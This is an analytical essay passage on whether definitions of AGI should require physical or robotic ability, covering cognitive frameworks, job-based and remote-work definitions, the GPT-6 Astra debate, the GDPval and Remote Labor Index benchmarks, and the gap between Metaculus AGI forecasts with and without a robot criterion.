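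Morris and colleagues accept that physical ability makes a system more general, but their scheme doesn't record it. A chatbot and a robot with the same mental abilities would get the same grade even if the robot could also cook dinner. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the scheme's two settings for generality with five levels. This would show progress in more detail, but a system would still need only to perform the full range of human cognitive tasks to reach the top level.

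DeepMind's later framework brings physical abilities back in, at least nominally. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and "generation", the ability to produce outputs. Generation covers text, speech, computer control and motor control, which the paper defines as controlling "a body or robotic actuators". Three of the eight people who wrote *Levels of AGI*, including Legg, also worked on this framework.

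To apply the method, evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They would then report what share of these people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary systems and give no scores for real ones, because they think existing tests have large gaps in areas such as learning and social cognition.

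Whether an AGI would need motor control under this framework depends on how task results are combined, which Burnell and colleagues leave open. The simplest method they suggest is to combine the results of all the tasks within a faculty. A chatbot that writes and speaks far better than most people might then beat the median person on generation even if it couldn't control any movement. If evaluators instead required a good result on every ability in the list, the framework would contain a physical requirement. Burnell and colleagues write that sensing touch, smell and temperature could be very useful to a machine that cooks or works in a factory, but that it isn't clear how much these senses matter for intelligence, so this first version of the framework doesn't cover them in detail.

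### The case for leaving the body out

In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) call their model of AGI the Helen-Hawking model, after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who became almost completely paralysed. In this model, an AGI thinks as well as a person but need not match a person's senses or dexterity. It does need some way to perceive the world and act on it, and they suggest that a screen, keyboard and mouse could be enough. They also expect it to be excellent at using tools.

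Stephen Hawking's paralysis left him unable to make a cup of coffee, but nobody thinks he lacked general intelligence. If a person can have general intelligence without being able to do manual work, then manual ability isn't necessary for it, and anyone who requires it of machines should justify the stricter standard.

The example of Stephen Hawking is a good argument against requiring the coffee test for intelligence, but the same reasoning counts against part of Hendrycks and colleagues' own definition. Blind and deaf people are generally intelligent too, yet visual and auditory processing make up 20% of the AGI score, and the visual and auditory parts of working memory add another six points. Helen Keller would have had trouble earning any of those 26 points, and Hawking would have lost a few for speed. One could reply that a full score is only meant to be sufficient for general intelligence,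 so a system with a lower score might also have it. But then Hawking's example no longer explains why the list includes sight and not touch, particularly since Keller learned language through touch.

Hawking is also an imperfect example because he was able-bodied until he became ill as a young man. Keller could use her hands. People who have been unable to move since birth are better examples, though even they have always had bodily sensation.

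A second argument for excluding physical tasks is that limits in a system's hardware aren't limits in its intelligence. Connecting a chatbot to a better robotic gripper doesn't make it more intelligent. A capable system could therefore fail a physical test because its robot hardware is poor. This is also a practical problem, because a lab with more money for robots could get a higher score from the same software.

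Burnell and colleagues complicate this argument by recommending that evaluators test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be impossible to separate. They admit that a system can then seem to gain intelligence from its surroundings, like a person who picks up a calculator. If a calculator can count as part of the system, it is hard to see why a robot arm never could.

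### The case against

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold that ranking mental abilities above physical ones is a value judgement with consequences. A definition influences what researchers and investors think is worth building. If AGI means mental work, machines that could lift patients or clean houses may look like a side project. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was already criticising AI's neglect of embodiment in 1976.

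Their criticism predates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, who give a reason for excluding physical tasks. It still applies to Levels of AGI, where the exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the principle that systems should be tested on real-world tasks people value. Morris and colleagues count social and artistic value as well as financial value, so these tasks surely include physical ones such as cooking a meal for a friend.

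Defenders of exclusion can accept that leaving out manual skill is a value judgement and reply that requiring it is one too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite disability advocates who say that standard intelligence tests are unfair to disabled people, and a test of general intelligence that required working hands would be open to the same complaint. Either choice therefore needs a defence, and pointing out that exclusion is a value judgement doesn't settle which is right.

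Blili-Hamelin and colleagues seem to be correct that physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones. "Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen" is no vaguer than "write a good essay". A better argument for excluding physical tasks is that physical tests are harder to repeat and to interpret, since a failure might be caused by a motor.

Another objection is that physical skill itself takes intelligence. A person who catches a slipping glass notices the slip, predicts the fall and chooses a grip in a fraction of a second. Much of the difference between a clumsy robot and a competent one lies in the software that handles these steps. This seems to justify a narrower exclusion than the one Hendrycks and colleagues make, because their reason applies to bad hardware but not to bad control of good hardware.

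Burnell and colleagues separate deciding what to do from carrying it out, and count only the execution as generation. On this view, planning how to catch a glass belongs to reasoning and problem solving, which a cognitive test can examine without a robot. But the distinction is less clear for fast movements than for slow ones, since catching a glass, for example, has no moment when planning stops and execution starts.

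Defenders can also point again to Hawking, who was intelligent even though he couldn't catch a glass. But he couldn't because of damage to his nerves, and if they had been restored, he would probably have relearned the movement with practice. An AI system that still can't use a good robot body after plenty of practice lacks something he had. A fair compromise might be to require the ability to learn to control a body, and to provide the system with a decent one for the test. Voss and Jovanović come close to this when they require an AGI to learn sequences of actions by imitation and by trial and error, though they would let it do so on a computer.

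Another reason for caution about borrowing human intelligence tests is that a high score on mental abilities is much weaker evidence about a machine's untested abilities than about a person's. The tests can leave out making a sandwich because almost everyone who does well on them can make one, or could if not for a disability. Machines don't follow this pattern. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be bizarre in a healthy adult.

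### Separate scales instead of one line

Measuring physical ability separately avoids the choice between including and excluding it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, does this in its 2025 AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine scales with five levels each. Seven scales cover abilities such as language, problem solving and vision, and the other two cover manipulation and robotic intelligence. Readers can ignore those two if they think robots are irrelevant, or use them to see how far behind robots are.

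*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) similarly makes embodiment one of several axes, alongside tool use, social coordination and economic output. The axes measure what a system does on its own once deployed, and the paper presents them as a complement to CHC-based definitions, which measure the system's abilities.

Another option is to grade robots on a separate scale. *Toward Embodied AGI*, a 2025 review by Wang and Sun, proposes five levels, from robots that can do single tasks to all-purpose robots. This scale is useful for tracking progress in robotics, but its top level combines mental and physical abilities, so a forecast for that level raises the same question as a forecast for AGI with a physical requirement.

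Separate scales are better for forecasting than a single threshold, because a forecaster can give a date for each. But no one can tell from them whether AGI has arrived, which headline writers and the parties to some contracts want to know.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the remark. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

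Business Standard used results from computer tasks to compare Astra with the Charter's definition. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a multi-step workflow. The Charter refers to "economically valuable work" in general, so Business Standard implicitly treated it as a definition about office work.

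Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that even a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, while the real world is open-ended.

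The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the most prominent critics, has supported definitions of AGI both with and without physical tasks. In 2022 he proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. In 2025 he co-signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes no physical tasks. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He expected it to do best where answers are easy to check, which suggests that he meant messy problems in general more than robotics.

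His reply to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived was about evidence and definitions. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his view that Astra had made real advances in areas such as programming but hadn't shown the general abilities that AGI requires. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he also shared a ten-point definition and argued that Astra met only one or two of the points. Even if one of the ten was about physical skill, by his count Astra would still miss at least seven of the others.

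Neither Astra's supporters nor its critics appear to have based their case on physical ability. Similarly, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists things that AI systems can't do, but mentions making a sandwich only in parentheses.

This is fairly weak evidence that people now use "AGI" mainly for mental abilities, because a critic who thinks a model fails at desk work has no need to mention cooking. The physical question would matter more for a model to which the other objections no longer applied. Marcus would then have to decide whether to keep his requirement that an AGI be able to work as a cook.

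## Definitions based on jobs: all paid work or only remote work

Some definitions of AGI set the bar by the jobs a system can do. This avoids much of the argument about what intelligence is, since employers already have ways of telling whether someone can do the work. People can still disagree about whether AGI requires physical ability, because paid work includes physical jobs such as cooking, roofing and dishwashing.

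### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test that included manual jobs. AI programs would pass if they could "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Until then, their score would be the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reprints the sample of occupations he gave to show what he meant, which includes roofer's helper, maid and housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner, and computer programmer. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) showed the same 22 occupations and said that the full list had more than 1,500.

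Eight of the 22 jobs are clearly manual, such as dishwasher, small engine repairer and hand packer. On a generous reading, someone could do another eight mostly from home, including paralegal, proofreader and marriage counsellor. The remaining six, including receptionist, security guard and tour guide, require someone on site but usually take little dexterity. Software that did the eight home-based jobs perfectly and nothing else would score 8/22, or about 36%.

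This calculation gives every occupation the same weight, which Nilsson's wording allows but does not require. Geographers as a group would count as much as retail salespeople, although there are far more retail salespeople. Weighting occupations by their number of workers seems more sensible if the aim is to measure how much human work machines can do.

It is also unclear how much human work an AI must be able to do to qualify. "The jobs ordinarily performed by humans" seems to mean all of them, but *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a paper that collects definitions, quotes a weaker version from Nilsson, in which human-level AI implies that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated".

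A system that can't do manual jobs fails a test that requires it to do every job, but it might pass one that requires only most paid tasks.

Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose machines. His score doesn't measure this generality, since a separate machine for each occupation would also earn full marks. Adams and colleagues adopted his proposal as their "pragmatic goal for AGI", but the same paper describes the final goal as human-level performance across "cognitive and intellectual abilities". The pragmatic goal clearly includes physical work such as helping a roofer, but it is doubtful that the final goal does.

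Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and he answered that humans do all of those jobs. No single person does all of them, however. The MIRI article, which leans toward Nilsson's test, suggests setting a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. It admits that this is a bit unfair, but argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI would learn much faster. This argument is stronger for paralegals than for roofers. A perfect memory and fast thinking greatly shorten the study of case law, but they don't speed up practice on a real roof, so an AGI might not learn roofing much faster than a person unless it could learn most of the job in simulation.

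For *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, the OECD asked experts to rate AI and robots on 13 tasks from six occupations, covering reasoning, language and physical skill. It had to develop new ways to collect the ratings, because real jobs mix many abilities, take place in disorderly surroundings and are often unfamiliar to computer scientists. Expert ratings are weaker evidence than watching a machine attempt the job.

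Employment figures can't replace such tests. Nilsson pointed out that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. In the Foresight Institute article, Hall adds that people might keep working even after machines could do every job better, because by Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a more productive party usually still gains by trading with a less productive one. Nilsson doesn't require the machines to be cheap, but the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) used in a well-known series of expert surveys does.

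### How OpenAI's leaders read the Charter

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify whether that includes manual jobs. Taken literally, the phrase includes bricklaying, because people pay for it. But OpenAI's leaders mostly seem to have computer work in mind.

R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that in the first half of 2026 Greg Brockman considered himself "basically 70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI. He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost "any intellectual task of how you use your computer", though its abilities would still be uneven. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes him as saying that text models will lead to AGI, while robotics is "still a little bit in the research phase". His idea of AGI therefore probably doesn't require robotics, although he may also expect text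 models to end up controlling robots.

The 2021 closure of OpenAI's robotics division is even weaker evidence that the Charter excludes physical work, because the company has not abandoned robotics. In the same interview, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was continuing its research on Sora, its video model, for use in robotics.

In September 2026, IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) reported that Brockman based his claim of an "AGI era" on the ability of models such as GPT-6 Astra to work alone for long periods and operate a computer. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* listed OpenAI's examples of what Astra could do, including filling out tax returns, drawing architectural visualisations and ordering food. Astra does all of these tasks on a screen, and none requires it to do physical work such as cooking the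 food.

These remarks are evidence of what Brockman means by AGI, but they don't amend the Charter, and he has an interest in the reading that his company's products come closest to satisfying. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines the term differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, when reporters asked Brockman whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a very poorly defined term" at best. Now that no contract depends on the definition, OpenAI has less reason to decide whether it covers physical work such as bricklaying.

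### Drop-in remote workers and "powerful AI"

Remote-work definitions exclude physical tasks by counting only work that a person could do entirely through a computer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined an AI agent that joins a company much like a new employee. It learns how the company works, messages colleagues, uses the same software, and can independently complete a project that would take a person weeks.

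"Drop-in" means the employer doesn't have to reorganise the work around the AI. A chatbot that answers every question well but needs someone to break the project into questions would not qualify. Aschenbrenner was describing a kind of worker rather than writing a test, so the phrase doesn't specify how many different remote jobs the system must be able to do, though a strict definition would require all of them.

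Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every interface available to a person working remotely, and can carry out tasks that take days or weeks. The system has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

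Amodei sets a much higher bar than Aschenbrenner because he requires AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners, which few remote employees are. Someone could reasonably expect Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker years before Amodei's powerful AI, for reasons unrelated to robots.

Amodei's description treats robots more as something powerful AI may use than as something it must use. If every robot on the market is too clumsy to repair a pipe, a system can still be powerful AI without repairing any pipes. But definitions based on remote work can still include physical skill, because a person can operate a robot remotely through a computer. As robot hardware improves, people could do more manual jobs this way, and a system that had to match them at every remote job would need to control robots well. To avoid this, a definition should list the jobs it covers or count only those that can be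 done remotely as of a fixed date.

### How much work a person can do from home

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay more than average and account for 46% of wages. Dingel and Neiman classified occupations using O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database that includes surveys of workers. For example, they classified an occupation as impossible to do from home if most of its workers are outdoors every day or hardly ever use email. They then combined these classifications with the number of people in each occupation.

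In 2025 Matthew Barnett made a different estimate in *Consequences of automating remote work*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O\*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote, but few occupations consist mainly of such tasks.

| What is counted | Share that is remote | Points short of half |
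|---|---|---|
| US wages (Dingel and Neiman) | 46% | 4 |
| US jobs (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% | 13 |
| Job tasks (Epoch AI) | 34% | 16 |
| Occupations whose top three tasks are all remote (Epoch AI) | 18% | 32 |
| Occupations whose top five tasks are all remote (Epoch AI) | 13% | 37 |

An AI system that outperforms people at every job Dingel and Neiman class as doable from home, but can do no other job, would meet a remote-work definition of AGI. It would score 37% on Nilsson's test, with jobs weighted by number of workers. If "work" in the Charter includes all paid work, the system would not outperform people at "most" of it, whether measured by jobs or wages.

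A system that could do only remote work would be much further from doing a majority of jobs than from doing work worth a majority of wages. In an economy of 100 jobs that pay $100 altogether, in the same proportions as the US estimate, the 37 remote jobs would pay $46, or about $1.24 each, and the other 63 would pay $54, or about $0.86 each. The system would have to do 14 more jobs to reach a majority of jobs, but only five more, at average pay for in-person work, to reach a majority of wages. So even if the Charter includes physical work, it may require only a little of it. A system that could do all remote work and a few of the easier in-person jobs, such as picking items in a warehouse, might qualify long before any robot could work as a plumber.

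This depends on the 46% being about right, and it may be too high. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman see their 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home. They also applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that poorer economies had a smaller share of such jobs. The Charter refers to humans in general, so counting jobs worldwide would probably leave the remote-only system further from a majority.

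Actual rates of remote work support the rough size of the estimate. Brynjolfsson, Ozimek and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Americans Work Remotely?*, found that in October 2020, 31.6% of people who had stayed in work always worked from home, and another 21.9% did so sometimes or rarely. Just over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic, according to Chicago Booth, so ordinary habits are a poor guide to how much work can be done remotely.

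Some of the 63% of jobs that people can't do from home wouldn't need a skilled robot. Cashiers and security guards, for example, have to be present but do little heavy or delicate manual work. A reader of Second Thoughts put physical-labour-intensive industries at more than a quarter of US GDP, well below 63%. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a share of GDP and the other a share of jobs, and manual industries also employ accountants. Still, it suggests that much of the work between "remote" and "manual" requires presence more than dexterity. If customers would accept a screen at the shop counter, software could take over some of this work without a body.

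### Jobs that are partly remote

Barnett's results differ from Dingel and Neiman's partly because many jobs mix remote and in-person tasks. Suppose ten people each spend half their time writing reports and half visiting building sites. Software that writes the reports perfectly would score 50% under a definition based on tasks and zero under one based on whole jobs.

Barnett also suggests that the two studies applied different standards. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue during a lockdown, when people accepted substitutes they might otherwise have refused. For instance, doctors saw patients by video, perhaps with some loss of quality. Whether a doctor's job counts as remote therefore depends on how good remote care has to be, and so does whether an AI that could give consultations only by video would count as able to do the job.

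Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, discusses Amodei's suggestion that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% may expand to fill the day. A lawyer might then become far more productive, or a firm might need fewer lawyers. EIG accepts that tasks are the right place to start, but warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the automated tasks one by one.

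This makes automated jobs hard to count. If software takes over the reports in the ten mixed jobs, employers may combine the site visits into five full-time jobs. The ten old jobs would be gone and half the workers would no longer be needed, but the software still couldn't do any of the five new jobs. Nilsson's score would depend on whether the examiner used the old list of jobs or the new one.

### Automation changes what work is worth

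The term "economically valuable" is also a problem because automation changes prices. When machines made farming far more productive, farm output grew but farming's share of the economy shrank. Barnett notes that agriculture is now only about 1–2% of US GDP. In Britain's Industrial Revolution, by contrast, powered machinery made textiles a key part of the economy.

Which path remote work takes depends on how easily it can replace other work. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Below 1, the two kinds of work mostly need each other, and remote work loses value share as it becomes abundant. Above 1, it can replace much of the other work and gains share. Barnett uses a standard formula for total output:

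Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is the amount of remote labour, N is the amount of other labour, α sets the initial weight of remote work, and A stands for technology. If each kind of labour earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, remote labour's share of all earnings is:

αR^ρ / [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]

When remote labour (R) and other labour (N) both equal 1 and α is 34%, remote work earns 34% of the total. If AI then multiplies remote labour by 100 while other labour stays the same, the remote share falls to about 0.5% with Barnett's pessimistic value of σ = 0.5, or rises to about 97% with his optimistic value of σ = 10.

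The AI system has the same abilities in both cases. In the first case, it can't do nearly all of what is now valuable work, and it would have to master physical jobs to do "most" of it. In the second case, it does most economically valuable work without a body.

Barnett thinks σ is probably above 1. During the pandemic, US GDP fell by only about 9% although roughly a third of workers moved to remote work. Estimates for skilled and unskilled labour, which he uses as a stand-in for remote and other work, mostly range from 1 to 3, and may be closer to 4 after correcting for publication bias. His low value of 0.5 comes from studies of substitution between food and other goods, which can't replace food for a starving person.

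The pandemic evidence shows that many people could do their existing tasks from home, but not that a hundred times more office work could make up for a shortage of roofers. Barnett grants that the economy may have coped because more tasks were remote to begin with. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, Dingel and Neiman say that the jobs people can do at home and those they can't are likely to complement each other in important ways, which would point to a lower σ.

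Barnett calculates that automating remote work could double US GDP even at σ = 0.5, and he thinks a tenfold expansion is probable. If he is even roughly right, remote-only AI is worth forecasting separately, whatever it is called. A forecast that uses the Charter's wording could avoid the price problem by measuring value at a fixed year's wages.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks test AI on samples of paid work. OpenAI introduced one of them, GDPval, in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared the AI's file with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

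At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These percentages include ties, but the Charter requires systems to outperform people.

For GDPval, OpenAI chose occupations that consist mostly of digital work and tested only the digital part. Nursing is one of these occupations, so a model could match nurses on every nursing task in GDPval without being able to take a patient's blood pressure. The original tasks also provide clear instructions and all the necessary files at the start, whereas real office work often involves finding out what the client wants, dealing with colleagues and revising a draft after criticism. These abilities are much of what would make an AI a drop-in worker.

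The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to what the freelancer delivered. At launch, AI agents succeeded on less than 2.5% of the projects, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*.

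The Washington Post (2026) describes one attempt, an interactive dashboard of data from the World Happiness Report. It looked adequate at first glance, but a client would probably have rejected it because some countries had no data, labels overlapped, and the legends had the wrong colours or none.

The two results from autumn 2025, nearly 48% and less than 2.5%, come from different samples of remote work. GDPval has many documents, slides and spreadsheets, which chat models produce fairly well. The Remote Labor Index has many projects that require design software or several kinds of file, and they typically take longer than GDPval's tasks. Neither sample represents all remote work. The index also leaves out projects that need teamwork or back-and-forth with the client, so the social parts of a job don't explain its low score.

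The index's launch result shows that in October 2025 AI systems were still far from meeting a strict remote-work definition of AGI, for reasons unrelated to robotics. The result is weak evidence about the models of autumn 2026, and the index's creators planned to update it as new models came out.

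## Forecasting questions with and without a robot condition

Benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index measure what AI systems can do now, while forecasting sites collect estimates of when AI will meet some written standard. Two questions on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts into a single community prediction, are often cited as forecasts of AGI. The general-AI question requires a system that can build a model car, but the weakly-general-AI question has no robot criterion. In late October 2026 their median dates were about 3.2 years apart. That gap does not show how much time robotics adds to the wait for AGI, because the questions differ in many other ways.

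### What the two questions require

The weakly-general-AI question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened in January 2020. The general-AI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), followed in August. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, hosts a copy of the general-AI question under the same title, with the full criteria. One system has to do all of the following:

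- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who have instructions to ask difficult questions and expose the machine.
- Assemble a detailed model car from instructions that a person could read.
- Score at least 90% on average on a large set of exam-style questions from many subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

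Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% in every subject. The version of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* stored in February 2026 no longer includes that condition, so the question has become slightly easier to satisfy.

The weakly-general-AI question has four criteria of its own, all meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

| Ability | Weakly-general-AI question | General-AI question |
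|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average on questions from many subjects |
| Technical problems | 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US university admissions exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
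| Learning a game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a model car |

A system could meet every criterion of the general-AI question and still fail the easier-sounding one, because it had never learned the video game or had been trained on too many SAT exams. The SAT condition could easily cause trouble. One commenter on a related Manifold betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, doubted that any developer would keep exam questions out of its training data just to meet Metaculus's criteria.

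The model car, a harder Turing test and harder written tests therefore widen the gap between the two medians, while the game and the SAT condition narrow it. To isolate the car's effect, the same forecasters would have to answer the general-AI question with and without the car requirement.

### The model-car criterion

The kit is a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979. The criterion first requires "general robotic capabilities", but the demonstration it requires from a developer is much narrower.

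The system only has to assemble the car "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so it doesn't need a body of its own, and it doesn't need to walk or find its way around a strange house, as a robot in the coffee test does. A developer could connect a language model to two arms bolted to a workbench, with grippers made for small parts. If nobody has built good enough hands, the system might know exactly how to build the car but be unable to demonstrate it. The wording doesn't make clear whether the ability to do it with better hands would count.

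The criterion requires only one successful demonstration. It sets no time limit and doesn't rule out practising on the same kit for months, or trying repeatedly and publishing the one success. This makes it easier to meet than it sounds, but still not easy, because small errors add up over a long job. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes would need around 170 attempts on average to finish a 100-step job once. As of February 2026, robots had managed only parts of furniture assembly.

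The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to name the parts and describe its progress while it builds. This requirement is meant to rule out simply packaging together a chatbot, an exam-taking program and an assembly robot. It is less clear whether a general model that directs a separately trained robot controller would qualify. That arrangement did better than GPT-6 Astra alone in the October tests.

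The question could also resolve without anyone building the car. It resolves at the first of three events: a direct demonstration of all four criteria, a "confident credible statement" from developers that an existing system can satisfy them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen. The developer statement could matter a lot, because companies have little commercial reason to assemble model cars. A company whose robots already build more complicated things might just state that they could assemble a Ferrari kit. A general claim of AGI shouldn't be enough. When OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, he didn't say that Astra met these criteria.

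The official date is when the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. The question can therefore resolve to a date that has already passed.

### How the medians have moved

Most of the medians below come from archived copies of Metaculus pages. The 2022 figures come from Hadshar's write-up of a forecasting tournament held that year. The number of forecasters is in brackets where the copy includes it.

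| Source and date | Weakly-general-AI median | General-AI median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar, 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| Metaculus, 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 (1,554) | – | – |
| Metaculus, 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (1,499) | – |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (1,663) | – | – |
| Metaculus, 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 (1,741) | – |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 (1,700) | June 2033 (1,800) | 5.7 years |
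| Longterm Wiki, 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 (1,800) | – |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (1,700) | February 2033 (1,900) | 4.6 years |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (1,800) | 8 November 2030 (1,900) | 3.2 years |

A page's storage date isn't always the date of the forecast on it. A copy of Metaculus's general-AI question stored in November 2025 has a median of 29 November 2031, but this forecast must be from before late February 2025. The copy lists 1,421 forecasters, fewer than the 1,499 of February 2025, and the total normally only grows. Using the storage date would wrongly suggest that the median moved a year and a half earlier in the weeks after the October 2025 copy.

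The misdated copy also shows why it's risky to combine copies from different months. Subtracting the December 2024 median for weakly general AI from the February 2025 median for general AI gives a gap of 3.3 years. If the misdated copy is really from around December 2024, the gap at that time was about five years.

Between October 2025 and October 2026 the gap shrank by about two and a half years, almost entirely because the general-AI median moved about two years and seven months earlier. The weakly-general median moved by only six weeks. The medians alone don't show whether forecasters became much more optimistic about robots, became more optimistic about the harder mental tests, or started to expect that a developer would simply declare the criteria met.

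The gap also depends on which part of the forecasts you compare. In the October 2026 copy, the dates by which forecasters give a 25% chance are a year and a half apart (23 September 2026 and 26 March 2028), while the dates for a 75% chance are about seven years apart (November 2029 and October 2036). The 3.2-year gap is therefore between the middles of two wide distributions, and the forecasts differ most on what happens if progress is slow.

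These medians may already be out of date. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that several prominent forecasters had brought their AI timelines forward after a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

### What an extra criterion does to a median date

Adding a criterion cannot make a question resolve earlier, but how far it delays the median date depends on how the criteria are related. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of meeting all the mental criteria by 2028, 70% by 2030 and 85% by 2032. For the robot criterion, she gives 30%, 50% and 65% for the same years. Without the robot criterion, her median date is 2028.

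For any year, let *m* be the chance that AI has met the mental criteria by then and *r* the chance that it has met the robot criterion. The chance that it has met both must lie within these limits:

max(0, *m* + *r* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*m*, *r*)

The upper limit applies when the other has happened whenever the less likely one has. The lower limit applies when the two overlap as little as possible. In 2030, for example, the chances are 70% and 50%, which add up to 120%, so the chance of both is at least 20%. If the two are independent, meaning that learning whether one has happened doesn't change the chance of the other, the chance of both is *m* × *r*.

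| | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2032 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental criteria alone | 50% | 70% | 85% | 2028 |
| Robot criterion alone | 30% | 50% | 65% | 2030 |
| Both, as closely tied as possible | 30% | 50% | 65% | 2030 |
| Both, independent | 15% | 35% | 55% | About 2031.5 |
| Both, overlapping as little as possible | 0% | 20% | 50% | 2032 |

The robot criterion delays her median by two to four years, depending on the case, although her opinion of robots is the same in each. If she treats the two as independent, her median for both is later than her median for either one.

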